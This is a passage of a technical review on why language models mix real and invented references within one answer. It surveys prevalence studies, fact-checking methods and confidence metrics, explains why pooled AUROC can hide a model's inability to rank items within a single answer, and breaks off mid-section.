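# Telling real from invented entries within a single language-model answer

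## Background: answers that mix real and invented entries

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use such programs to answer questions, and many questions ask for a list: papers on a topic, court cases on a point of law, members of a team. The answer often holds real entries and invented ones side by side, in the same format and the same confident tone. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, print one such list, the reply to a request for five existing references on planning and scheduling in artificial intelligence. Here it is, with what a search turns up for each title:

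1. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Real: the standard textbook of the field, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.
2. *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice*. Real: Salido (2010), in *Introduction to planning, scheduling and constraint satisfaction*, cites it as a 2004 book by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso.
3. *Principles of Artificial Intelligence: Planning*. Doubtful: Nils Nilsson published a *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* in 1980, without the last word.
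4. *AI Planning, Scheduling, and Constraint Satisfaction: From theory to practice*. Nearly real: Castillo, Borrajo and colleagues (2005) edited a volume whose title differs only in lacking the "AI".
5. *Intelligent Scheduling Systems*. Real: Brown and Scherer (1995) edited a book of exactly this name.

Other lists in the same study contain more clear-cut inventions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, produced *Program Semantics, Higher-Order Types, and Step Counting*, and a manual search found nothing close to it. GPT-4 also produced *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, which exists, and a reader can't tell from the wording which title is real.

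Real and invented entries might differ in the model's answers to further questions about each entry, in the confidence figure it gives for each, or in the numbers it computes internally while writing them.

### How a model writes a reference

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product over its tokens:

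$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts real text well.

Suppose the text so far ends in "Automated Planning: Theory and". A model whose training data cite that book hundreds of times will put almost all its probability on "Practice". Now suppose the text ends in an invented title followed by "by". The probability may spread over dozens of surnames that are common in the field, with a few percent on each. The software picks one anyway, and the surname looks just like a remembered one. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, describe the typical result as a blend of familiar author names, prestigious venues and the vocabulary of the topic. (A wide spread isn't proof of error. At the start of a new entry there may be hundreds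 of real papers that would serve equally well, and the probability spreads over those too.)

A language model that has only the prompt and its weights answers from memory, without consulting a catalogue. When search is on, the software runs a query and adds the results to the model's input, so the model can copy a title instead of reconstructing it. Copying isn't guaranteed, though, because the model still generates the answer token by token.

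The model passes each token through a series of layers, usually several dozen, before producing probabilities for the next token. Each layer updates the token's vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, using the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Users never see hidden states, but anyone with access to the model's weights can record them.

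A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on such recordings. They take the hidden state $h$ at, say, the last token of each of several thousand references that they have already labelled real or invented, and fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the real ones and near 0 for the invented ones. If the fitted probe also sorts references outside its training set, then the hidden states carry information that separates real from invented. It doesn't follow that the model uses this information when it writes.

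### What the word "hallucination" covers

Researchers apply this word to several different failures. The simplest is the fabricated item, which corresponds to nothing real. For example, Xu and colleagues found that a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, cited an article on watermarking source code that is in no database. The citation credited the article to "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in a "Journal of Software Engineering".

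An erroneous item is a real thing with wrong details. Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 conference paper that cites Kenny and Keane's work on "twin-systems" with the right authors and venue but a title quite unlike the published one. The paper predates ChatGPT, and people make this sort of mistake without a language model.

A model may also produce a real entry by a lucky guess. It may generate the title of a survey that never appeared in its training data, because surveys tend to have titles of that form, and the survey may turn out to exist. The entry then passes every check, although nothing the model learned supports it. Agrawal and colleagues found this quite rare for titles. It is presumably less rare for a detail like the year, where only a handful of answers are plausible.

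An output is grounded if the training data support it, and correct if it matches the world. A lucky guess is correct but not grounded. The reverse can also happen. Xu and colleagues found 16 published papers that cite the 2020 paper *AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty* under a wrong title ending in "under data shift". They suspect that the error came from a "cite" button on the reviewing site OpenReview. If a model trained on those papers repeated the wrong title, its output would be grounded but incorrect, and a detector that responds only to how familiar an entry is would not flag it.

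*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, makes this distinction by judging hallucination against the model's training data and treating factuality separately. However, outsiders can rarely see the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that, for popular question sets, nobody has generally established that the training data contain the answers. Agrawal and colleagues used web search as a substitute, reasoning that most article titles in the training data also appear online. Their labels therefore record whether a title exists, and only approximately whether the training data included it.

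### Why references are the favoured test case

Agrawal and colleagues proposed invented references as a "model organism" for this research, as the fruit fly is for biology. A reference is a discrete item that either exists or doesn't. It also has fixed parts, such as authors, title, venue and year, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that publishers' databases record a correct value for each. Checking also takes little effort. When four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, an automatic search for the exact title matched each person's labels on at least 99.

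Checking references against a database takes more work when few of them are invented. Xu and colleagues built an automatic checker that flags a reference if no known title closely resembles it. They ran it on lists written by language models, where about half the entries were invalid, and a manual check of 400 flagged references found that 98% were invalid. On 2.2 million references from published papers, the same checker flagged 2,530, which sixteen people spent about a month checking. Only 739 were invalid. Another 1,301 proved valid after a longer search, and 490 pointed to websites, code and other non-academic sources. Absence from a database is therefore strong evidence that an entry in a model's list is invalid, but much weaker evidence for a reference in a published paper.

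References are also close to the easiest case to check, so good results on them may not carry over to other kinds of entries. No index exists for the claims in a policy memo or a biography. Even for references, a title check doesn't show whether a real paper supports the sentence citing it.

### How often models invent references

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, dating from December 2024 to September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30. Of the roughly 332,000 references they could read, 50.3% failed the title check. The failure rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, and was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.9% for GPT-5.

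These rates reflect the prompt as much as the models. It told each model to return exactly the requested number of references, with no explanations or apologies, so a model that could recall only seven real papers when asked for ten had to fill the other three places with something. Older figures also vary with the request. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who had models write short literature reviews and found that 18% of GPT-4's references were invented, against 55% of GPT-3.5's. When Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five titles on each of 200 computing topics, 46.8% were invented.

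Rates also vary a lot within one model. DeepSeek's was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the miscellaneous category of computer science. Across all models, 27.6% of entries dated 2000 were bad, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025.

One measurement by Xu and colleagues bears directly on whether real and invented entries differ inside the model. They repeated each request several times and computed a stability score, one minus the ratio of distinct titles to total titles, which is higher when titles recur more often. Valid references scored higher than invalid ones in every model tested. For DeepSeek, the scores were 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invalid ones. Fame probably explains part of the gap, since the titles that recur most are very well known.

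Thirteen models did poorly when asked directly whether references were valid. Each judged 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, and average accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models accepted only 30% of the valid references and flagged only 46% of the invalid ones. Scores below chance on both halves suggest that something about the choice of references or the scoring lowered the models' accuracy. The references also came from other people's papers, so the test doesn't show how well a model would judge references it had generated itself.

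### What reaches the literature

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references among 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, which holds journal articles. The researchers tried to match every title against bibliographic databases and then Google Scholar. Some real references always fail to match because of garbled text or obscure sources, and that failure rate stayed fairly level until late 2022. They counted the rise above that level as the invented share, which gives an estimate of the total but doesn't identify which references are invented. By August 2025, the invented share was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend held to the end of the year, the estimated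 total for 2025 is 146,932 invented references.

Invented references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references fail to match grew by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which half or more fail grew by only 0.1. Zhao and colleagues think this is probably because models produce lists that mix real and invented entries, and authors adopt entries without checking them all. Someone who spot-checks two or three references in a paper with so few failures will usually find nothing wrong.

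A separate audit in *The Lancet* also covered about 2.5 million papers, all from PubMed Central, but found a much lower rate. 林 (2026) interviewed the audit's lead author, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* and reports 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, up from about 4 in 2023. Zhao and colleagues' papers from the same archive average about 51 references each, so their 0.27% equals nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, more than twenty times as many. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Topaz describes false alarms as his team's hardest technical problem, whereas Zhao and colleagues count any new growth in untraceable references as invention. Both audits found that the steep rise began in mid-2024, so the trend is better supported than the level.

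### What search changes

Search should help, because a model that has just retrieved a paper doesn't have to reconstruct its title. Xu and colleagues found no improvement on average when they switched on search and step-by-step reasoning, with the share of bad references going from 52.7% to 54.8%. But they set those options through a third-party service that may not have activated the vendors' own search tools, so their result is weak evidence about search as most people use it.

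Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that ten commercial systems with built-in search gave as sources. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links were dead. Rao and colleagues counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it from any date, so a dead link to a real page that was never archived would also count. By this measure, 3–13% of all links were invented. Two research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Most of that difference comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links and let them revise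 their answers, dead links fell below 1%.

A reference with a working link can still contain errors. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete bibliography entry, with search turned on. The models got 83.6% of individual fields right, but only 50.9% of entries entirely right. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for much-cited papers. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search, though very new papers are also harder for a search engine to find.

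## Items, labels and measures of confidence

An item is one separately checkable unit of an answer, and its size affects every count and score that follows. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch's two accuracy figures describe the same bibliography entries and differ only in whether an item is a field or a whole entry.

### The size of an item

Researchers mostly work with whole references, named entities or atomic claims. A whole reference is one entry in a list, with its authors, title and year. A named entity is a stretch of text that names something specific, such as a person, place, date or title. An atomic claim is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines an "atomic fact" the same way.

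A made-up sentence about a book from the list of planning references might read, "Ghallab, Nau and Traverso introduced the STRIPS language in *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice* (2006)." The book and its authors are real, but the book came out in 2004. STRIPS, a notation for planning problems, goes back to a 1971 paper by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson.

| What counts as an item | Items | False items |
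|---|---|---|
| Whole reference, checking only the title | 1 | 0 |
| Whole reference, checking every detail | 1 | 1 |
| Named entity: three surnames, STRIPS, the title, the year | 6 | 1 |
| Atomic claim: three on authorship, one on the year, one on what STRIPS is, one on where it came from | 6 | 2 |

The sentence is 0%, 100%, 17% or 33% wrong, depending on how it is scored. Even the entity count is debatable, since a strict checker might also mark STRIPS as an error because this real name appears in a false statement.

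Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, chose entities over claims because they wanted to flag errors while the model is still writing. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens. A claim usually has to be extracted by rewriting the finished sentence, and the rewritten claim no longer lines up with the original tokens. Obeso and colleagues argue that checking only entities misses few errors, because a false claim typically contains a fabricated or misused entity. But their annotations show that the boundary between entities and claims is blurry. In one legal text, their labeller marked the phrase "at his residence in San Diego", which is closer to a claim than to a name.

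Whole sentences are too coarse a unit for most purposes. Min and colleagues found that biographies written by ChatGPT had about 4.4 atomic facts per sentence and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

### Who decides that an item is false

Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A model split each biography into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. A model's FActScore is the average share of supported facts per biography, excluding refusals. When two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88–96% of facts, depending on the model that wrote it.

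The FActScore formula gives "irrelevant" facts no credit, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones. One sentence in the FActScore data credits the singer Ylona Garcia with appearances in three television shows, and it splits into eight facts. Four are supported, and two are unsupported because they place her in the second and third shows. Annotators marked the other two, which identify those programs as television shows, as irrelevant because they only elaborate on the unsupported ones. The sentence therefore scores 4 out of 8, although only two of its facts are errors about Garcia.

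Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on the source used to check it. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for 3. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that, of the biography claims the web supports, the person's Wikipedia article supports only two fifths. Two methods for improving factuality scored below the unmodified model when claims were checked against the web, but above it when they were checked against Wikipedia.

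Human labels cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic labeller. It retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and uses a language model to classify each fact as true or false. They report an error rate below 2%, but that is the error in a model's average score, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Individual labels are much less reliable. On ChatGPT's biographies, one version of the labeller came within 0.4 percentage points of the human average and another missed it by 6.8 points. Yet the second version was better at identifying unsupported facts, with an F1 score of 80 compared with 70.5 for the first. F1 combines the hit rate (the share of false items that a detector flags) with the share of flags that are correct. Research on item-level confidence depends on the individual labels, so an accurate average is not enough.

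SAFE, a later method, replaces the single Wikipedia page with Google Search. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe its steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic facts.
2. Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense on its own. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is uncheckable until it names the film.
3. Discard facts that are irrelevant to the question.
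4. Write a search query and run it, five times by default.
5. Judge from the results whether the fact has support.

This takes about 28 minutes and costs 50 cents per answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared the methods with the majority vote of three human annotators on 786 facts. FActScore's labeller agreed with the vote on 70% of facts and SAFE on 84%. Their own method, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if that fails, agreed on 89%. The annotators could search the whole internet, so FActScore's low figure partly reflects its narrower source.

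Splitting an answer into parts can also hide an error that lies in the combination. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes facts about two men called Dick Hanley, an American football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the paragraph scores 100%, although no single person fits the description. An invented reference with a real author and a real journal would also pass if a checker looked up only its parts.

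Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet mark each entity in an answer, search the web for it, and label it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They count both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so they may count a real but obscure paper as invented. In a test with planted errors, the labeller caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

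In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) dropped claims that were undecidable from the Wikipedia article, whereas Obeso and colleagues counted such claims as false. Of 100 biography claims, 83 had support, 5 contradicted the evidence, and 12 were undecidable. Counting those 12 as false would have given 17 false items instead of 5.

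### Scoring confidence against truth

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) represents an answer as a set of claims $c_1,\dots,c_n$. Each claim $c_i$ has a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a truth value $z_i$, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it's false. The same notation works for references and entities, whether $p_i$ comes from the model's own words or from a probe on its hidden states.

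The following constructed example illustrates the formulas, using calculated figures that do not come from any study. Suppose a model writes two answers, each listing five references. Answer A contains four real references and one invented one, and the model gives all five a confidence of 0.8. Answer B contains one real reference and four invented ones, and the model gives all five a confidence of 0.2.

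**Calibration error.** Sort the items into bins of similar confidence. For bin $m$, let $n_m$ be the number of items, $\bar p_m$ their average confidence and $\bar z_m$ the share that are true. The expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \bar z_m-\bar p_m\rvert$$

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence in items and how often those items are true. In the example it is 0, because 80% of the items given a confidence of 0.8 are true, as are 20% of those given 0.2.

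A model can get a low calibration error without distinguishing between individual items. Half of the ten references are real, so a model that put 0.5 on every one would also score 0. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2022) criticise the measure for encouraging this. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) points out that good overall calibration can also hide bad calibration within each topic. For example, items given a confidence of 0.8 might be correct 95% of the time in one field and 65% in another.

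**Brier score.** This is the average squared distance between confidence and truth, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-z_i)^2$$

The expected score is lowest when each $p_i$ equals the real probability that the item is true. The example scores 0.16, against 0.25 for putting 0.5 on everything. If all items in a bin share one confidence value, the score splits into three parts, with $\bar z$ for the share of true items overall:

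$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_m\tfrac{n_m}{n}(\bar p_m-\bar z_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_m\tfrac{n_m}{n}(\bar z_m-\bar z)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar z(1-\bar z)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is another measure of calibration error. Resolution, the useful part, grows when items with different confidence values are true at different rates. The example has $0-0.09+0.25=0.16$. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence a model states in words with confidence derived from agreement among repeated answers. Their calibration errors were 0.036 and 0.043, a difference within the margin of error, but the agreement-based confidence had more than twice the resolution.

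**AUROC.** Pick a true item and a false item at random. AUROC is the chance that the true one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. For $n_1$ true and $n_0$ false items,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Big(\mathbf 1[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[p_i=p_j]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, rescaled the confidence of a small Mistral model on questions about common misconceptions. Its calibration error fell from 0.241 to 0.057, and its AUROC stayed at 0.554.

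**Coverage and false discovery rate.** Suppose that a program keeps the items with confidence of at least $\tau$ and drops the rest. Coverage is the share of items that it keeps, and the false discovery rate is the share of the kept items that are false:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1[p_i\ge\tau]\qquad \text{FDR}=\frac{\sum_i\mathbf 1[p_i\ge\tau]\,(1-z_i)}{\sum_i\mathbf 1[p_i\ge\tau]}$$

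With $\tau=0.5$, the example has a coverage of 0.5 and a false discovery rate of 0.2, down from 0.5 with no filter. The hit rate is 0.8 because the program drops four of the five invented references. The false alarm rate, the share of true items it drops, is 0.2.

Studies may average the false discovery rate over questions instead of items, and *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) distinguishes the two versions, which can differ widely. If a program keeps ten items from the answer to one question, one of them false, and a single false item from the answer to another, the rate is 2/11, or 18%, over items and 55% over questions (the average of 10% and 100%).

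### Where an AUROC of 0.80 comes from

The constructed example does well on all these measures, with an AUROC of 0.80 and filtering that cuts the invented share from a half to a fifth. But the five references within each answer have identical scores, so a reader of Answer A or Answer B can't use the scores to tell which references to doubt.

Five real and five invented references make 25 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the real reference has the higher confidence, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise:

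| | Invented, A (0.8) | Invented, B (0.2) | Invented, B (0.2) | Invented, B (0.2) | Invented, B (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, A (0.8) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real, A (0.8) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real, A (0.8) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real, A (0.8) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real, B (0.2) | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The total is 20 out of 25, so the AUROC is 0.80. All 16 wins compare a real reference in A with an invented one in B. The eight pairs within a single answer are all ties, so the AUROC within each answer is 0.5, the same as guessing. The filter also failed to separate real from invented references within an answer. It kept all of Answer A, including the invented reference, and dropped all of Answer B, including the real one.

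An AUROC over items from all answers together is a pooled AUROC. One that compares only items of the same answer is a within-answer AUROC. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which deals with repeated attempts at reasoning problems, gives the relation between them:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of true–false pairs that come from the same group, which for lists means the same answer. In the example $\lambda$ is 8/25, and $0.32\times0.5+0.68\times0.94$ gives 0.80 again. With more answers, $\lambda$ shrinks quickly. Fifty lists like A and fifty like B make 62,500 pairs, of which only 400 come from the same list. Ranking all 400 correctly, instead of tying them, would raise the pooled AUROC from 0.800 to 0.803.

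Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. In another set of scores for the same two lists, the real references in A get 0.4 and the invented one 0.3, while the real one in B gets 0.9 and the invented ones 0.8. Every real reference outranks every invented one in its own list, so the within-answer AUROC is 1. The pooled AUROC is 9/25, or 0.36, which is worse than guessing. A researcher who used pooled AUROC to choose between the two sets of scores would pick the earlier set, which can't tell real from invented items within a list. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals and connects them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within every group vanishes or reverses in the combined data.

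The original scores would still help somebody decide which list to check first, but they aren't evidence that the model can tell its real references from its invented ones.

The gap also appears in real data, though the best measurements compare repeated answers to one question, not items in one answer. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them answer mathematics and science questions many times each. Each response was scored by how strongly the model preferred its top-ranked token to the twentieth-ranked one, on average. A correct response outscored an incorrect response to a different question 80.1% of the time, but outscored an incorrect response to the same question only 58.3% of the time. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost identical to the first figure, because only about 1% of the pairs came from the same question. One of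 Google's Gemma 4 models had an AUROC of 0.763 when responses were pooled, but 0.498 within questions.

Some of this gap comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both correct and incorrect responses, the score had an accuracy of 0.666 at ranking questions by difficulty and 0.615 at ranking responses to the same question. That difference is within the margin of error.

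Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found that calibration can be just as poor a guide to how well a confidence measure picks out the correct response to a question. They compared four ways of getting confidence scores from nine models. A verdict of 0 or 1 had the lowest calibration error after rescaling (0.005), but it identified the correct one of two responses to the same question only 52.2% of the time. The probability that the model assigns to the verdict "1" had a higher calibration error (0.030) but identified the correct response 62.3% of the time.

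A model may be able to tell ten references apart more easily than ten attempts at the same sum, because the references differ much more from each other in age, fame and topic. These percentages therefore aren't forecasts for lists of references.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

A true item wrongly labelled false looks like an overconfident error. Meyer and colleagues asked two models 100 trivia questions each and checked the answers automatically against a key. The check rejected some plainly correct answers, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Correcting the labels by hand and leaving out one disputed question raised accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for one model and from 88% to 91.9% for the other, and calibration improved a lot. In the biographies they studied, 15 of the 20 claims that an automatic labeller had marked as contradicted were supported or undecidable. But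 they inspected only items marked wrong, so their corrections could only make the models look better, and any false items marked true kept that label.

The effect on calibration is simple to calculate. Let $t$ be the real share of true items at some confidence level. Suppose that the labeller marks a share $a$ of true items as false and a share $b$ of false items as true. The measured share is then

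$$t'=t(1-a)+(1-t)\,b$$

With $a=b=0.1$, items that are true 90% of the time appear true 82% of the time, and items that are true 10% of the time appear true 18% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom.

Labelling errors distort AUROC more when false items are scarce. Suppose 90 of 100 items are true and the labeller has the same 10% error rates. The labeller marks 18 items as false, but 9 of those are true. A detector that ranks every item correctly would then get an AUROC of 0.74 instead of 1. One with a real AUROC of 0.70 would get 0.60, a smaller drop. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) also describes how wrong labels lower the measured performance of an informative score more than that of a weak one, which shrinks the difference between good and bad methods.

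This assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the model's confidence, but they may not be. If the labeller is also a language model and makes the same mistake as the model under test, it will mark a confident falsehood as correct, and the model will look better than it is.

### What a study has to report

To show that a model can tell items apart, a study needs the within-answer AUROC. If $M$ is the set of mixed answers, those with at least one true and one false item, then

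$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{a\in M}\text{AUROC}_a$$

Answers whose entries are all real or all invented contain no pairs of one real and one invented entry, so they drop out of the analysis, and the study should state how many mixed answers remain. A list of ten references with one invented has only nine such pairs, which makes its AUROC very noisy. Margins of error should come from resampling whole answers, because items in the same answer aren't independent.

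The average above weights each answer equally, as Zhou and colleagues do with questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead weight each question by its number of pairs, which gives more weight to evenly mixed ones. Their published formula also gives no credit for ties, so the constructed example would score 0 instead of 0.5. Studies therefore have to state how they weight items and how they treat ties before their numbers can be compared.

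A within-answer AUROC above 0.5 could come from something cruder than knowledge of the item, such as the item's position in the answer. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence were right, compared with 90.8% in later sentences, so a score that fell from the first item to the last would beat guessing. In lists of references, the year alone would predict the labels well, since recent entries are bad far more often than old ones. A study should report how well position, date and wording predict the labels without any access to the model.

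*PARALLAX* (2026) applies a check of this kind to every AUROC above 0.85. It compares the detector with a classifier that uses only the text, and repeats the test with shuffled labels, which should lower the AUROC to 0.5. On two sets of test questions, the text-only classifier beat a detector that uses hidden states.

Even a high within-answer AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold. For that, a study also has to report calibration, or coverage and false discovery rate at a threshold fixed in advance.

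### Which studies report within-answer figures

Studies usually report one AUROC per model and test set, and few calculate it separately for each response. Snel and Oh (2025) do both in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*. They tested signals such as entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Over the whole dataset, the best signals reached an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage and little more than 0.5 for later tokens. The averages per response followed the same pattern, but individual responses varied widely. However, their items are tokens rather than entries, and their models were working from supplied text, not from memory.

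*SpanUQ* (2026) offers a partial remedy by splitting its biography results according to how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page. The AUROC was 0.953 for the most famous subjects and 0.937 for the least famous, so differences in fame can't account for much of the score. But a model may still be more accurate about one person than about another who is equally famous. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) breaks its results down by model and dataset, but not by answer.

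| Study | Item | AUROC, with an example | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snel and Oh | Token | Nearly 0.8, first token of a passage | Whole dataset and each response |
| *SpanUQ* | Short span of text | 0.937–0.953, biographies | Fame of the subject |
| Obeso and colleagues | Named entity | 0.90, Llama-3.3-70B | Model and test set |
| *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* | Atomic claim | 0.72–0.79, biographies | Model and dataset |
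| Liu and Wang | Atomic claim | 0.667, FactBench | Model and benchmark |
| Abbasli and colleagues | Atomic claim | 0.623, GPT-4o on trivia | Model and dataset |
| Meyer and colleagues | Atomic claim | 0.884, biographies | All claims together |

Pooling claims across answers matters for biographies because the answers differ so much in difficulty. Min and colleagues found that the share of supported facts in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Even a score based only on the subject's fame would therefore rank many true claims above many false ones.

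A pooled figure may contain little information about single answers. Meyer and colleagues' 0.884, for example, is based on 83 supported and 5 contradicted claims, which make 415 pairs. Each biography has five claims, so a contradicted claim shares its biography with at most four supported ones. At most 20 of the 415 pairs, or about 5%, therefore compare claims from the same biography.

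## Why real and invented entries appear in the same answer

Answers written from memory often start well and get worse, and there are three competing explanations. The model may run out of facts it can recall reliably and guess the rest. An early error may lead to later ones, because the model continues from its own text. Or the model may become less accurate simply because the preceding text is long. If the main cause is running out of facts, a reader can judge each item largely on its own, but if errors cause further errors, a mistake in one item is also a reason to doubt the items after it.

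### Longer biographies

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested all three explanations on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. They asked it for biographies of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' set and varied only the length. In these biographies, 94.5% of the atomic facts were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, accuracy fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

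Most of the decline in accuracy seems to happen early. If every 100 words contained the same number of facts, and a long biography opened with the same facts as a short one, accuracy would be 94.5% in the first 100 words, 89.9% in the next 100 and 89.4% in the last 300.

To test whether preceding text affects accuracy, Zhao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words about a person's early life, followed by 200 words about the person's career. Accuracy in the career section was 92.50% after 100 words of early life and 92.26% after about 400. Putting personal life first made equally little difference. A few hundred words of preceding text therefore had almost no effect on accuracy, but the test didn't cover answers of many thousands of words.

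To test whether accuracy drops as the model runs out of well-known facts about a topic, researchers had GPT-4o write 400 words about early life and, separately, 400 about career. It also wrote two biographies with 200 words on each topic, so the total length was the same. The mixed biographies were 88.27% accurate and the single-topic ones 86.02%, and other pairs of topics gave similar gaps. This is as expected if the model runs out of facts, because 200 words use up fewer of the well-known facts about a topic than 400 do.

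Zhao, Liu and colleagues conclude that running out of facts, which they call "facts exhaustion", is the main cause of the decline. Their evidence is indirect, since they couldn't check which facts GPT-4o had stored. One of their examples also fits this explanation badly. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly gives 2009 as the year he became a chief justice. The 100-word version dates the same appointment to February 2010, so GPT-4o hadn't run out of facts about it.

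They tested whether errors spread in two ways. In the first test, they wrote each biography as a series of 0s for supported facts and 1s for unsupported ones, and measured how strongly each value correlates with the next. For such a series, the correlation is roughly a difference between two probabilities:

$$r_1\approx P(\text{error}\mid\text{error just before})-P(\text{error}\mid\text{no error just before})$$

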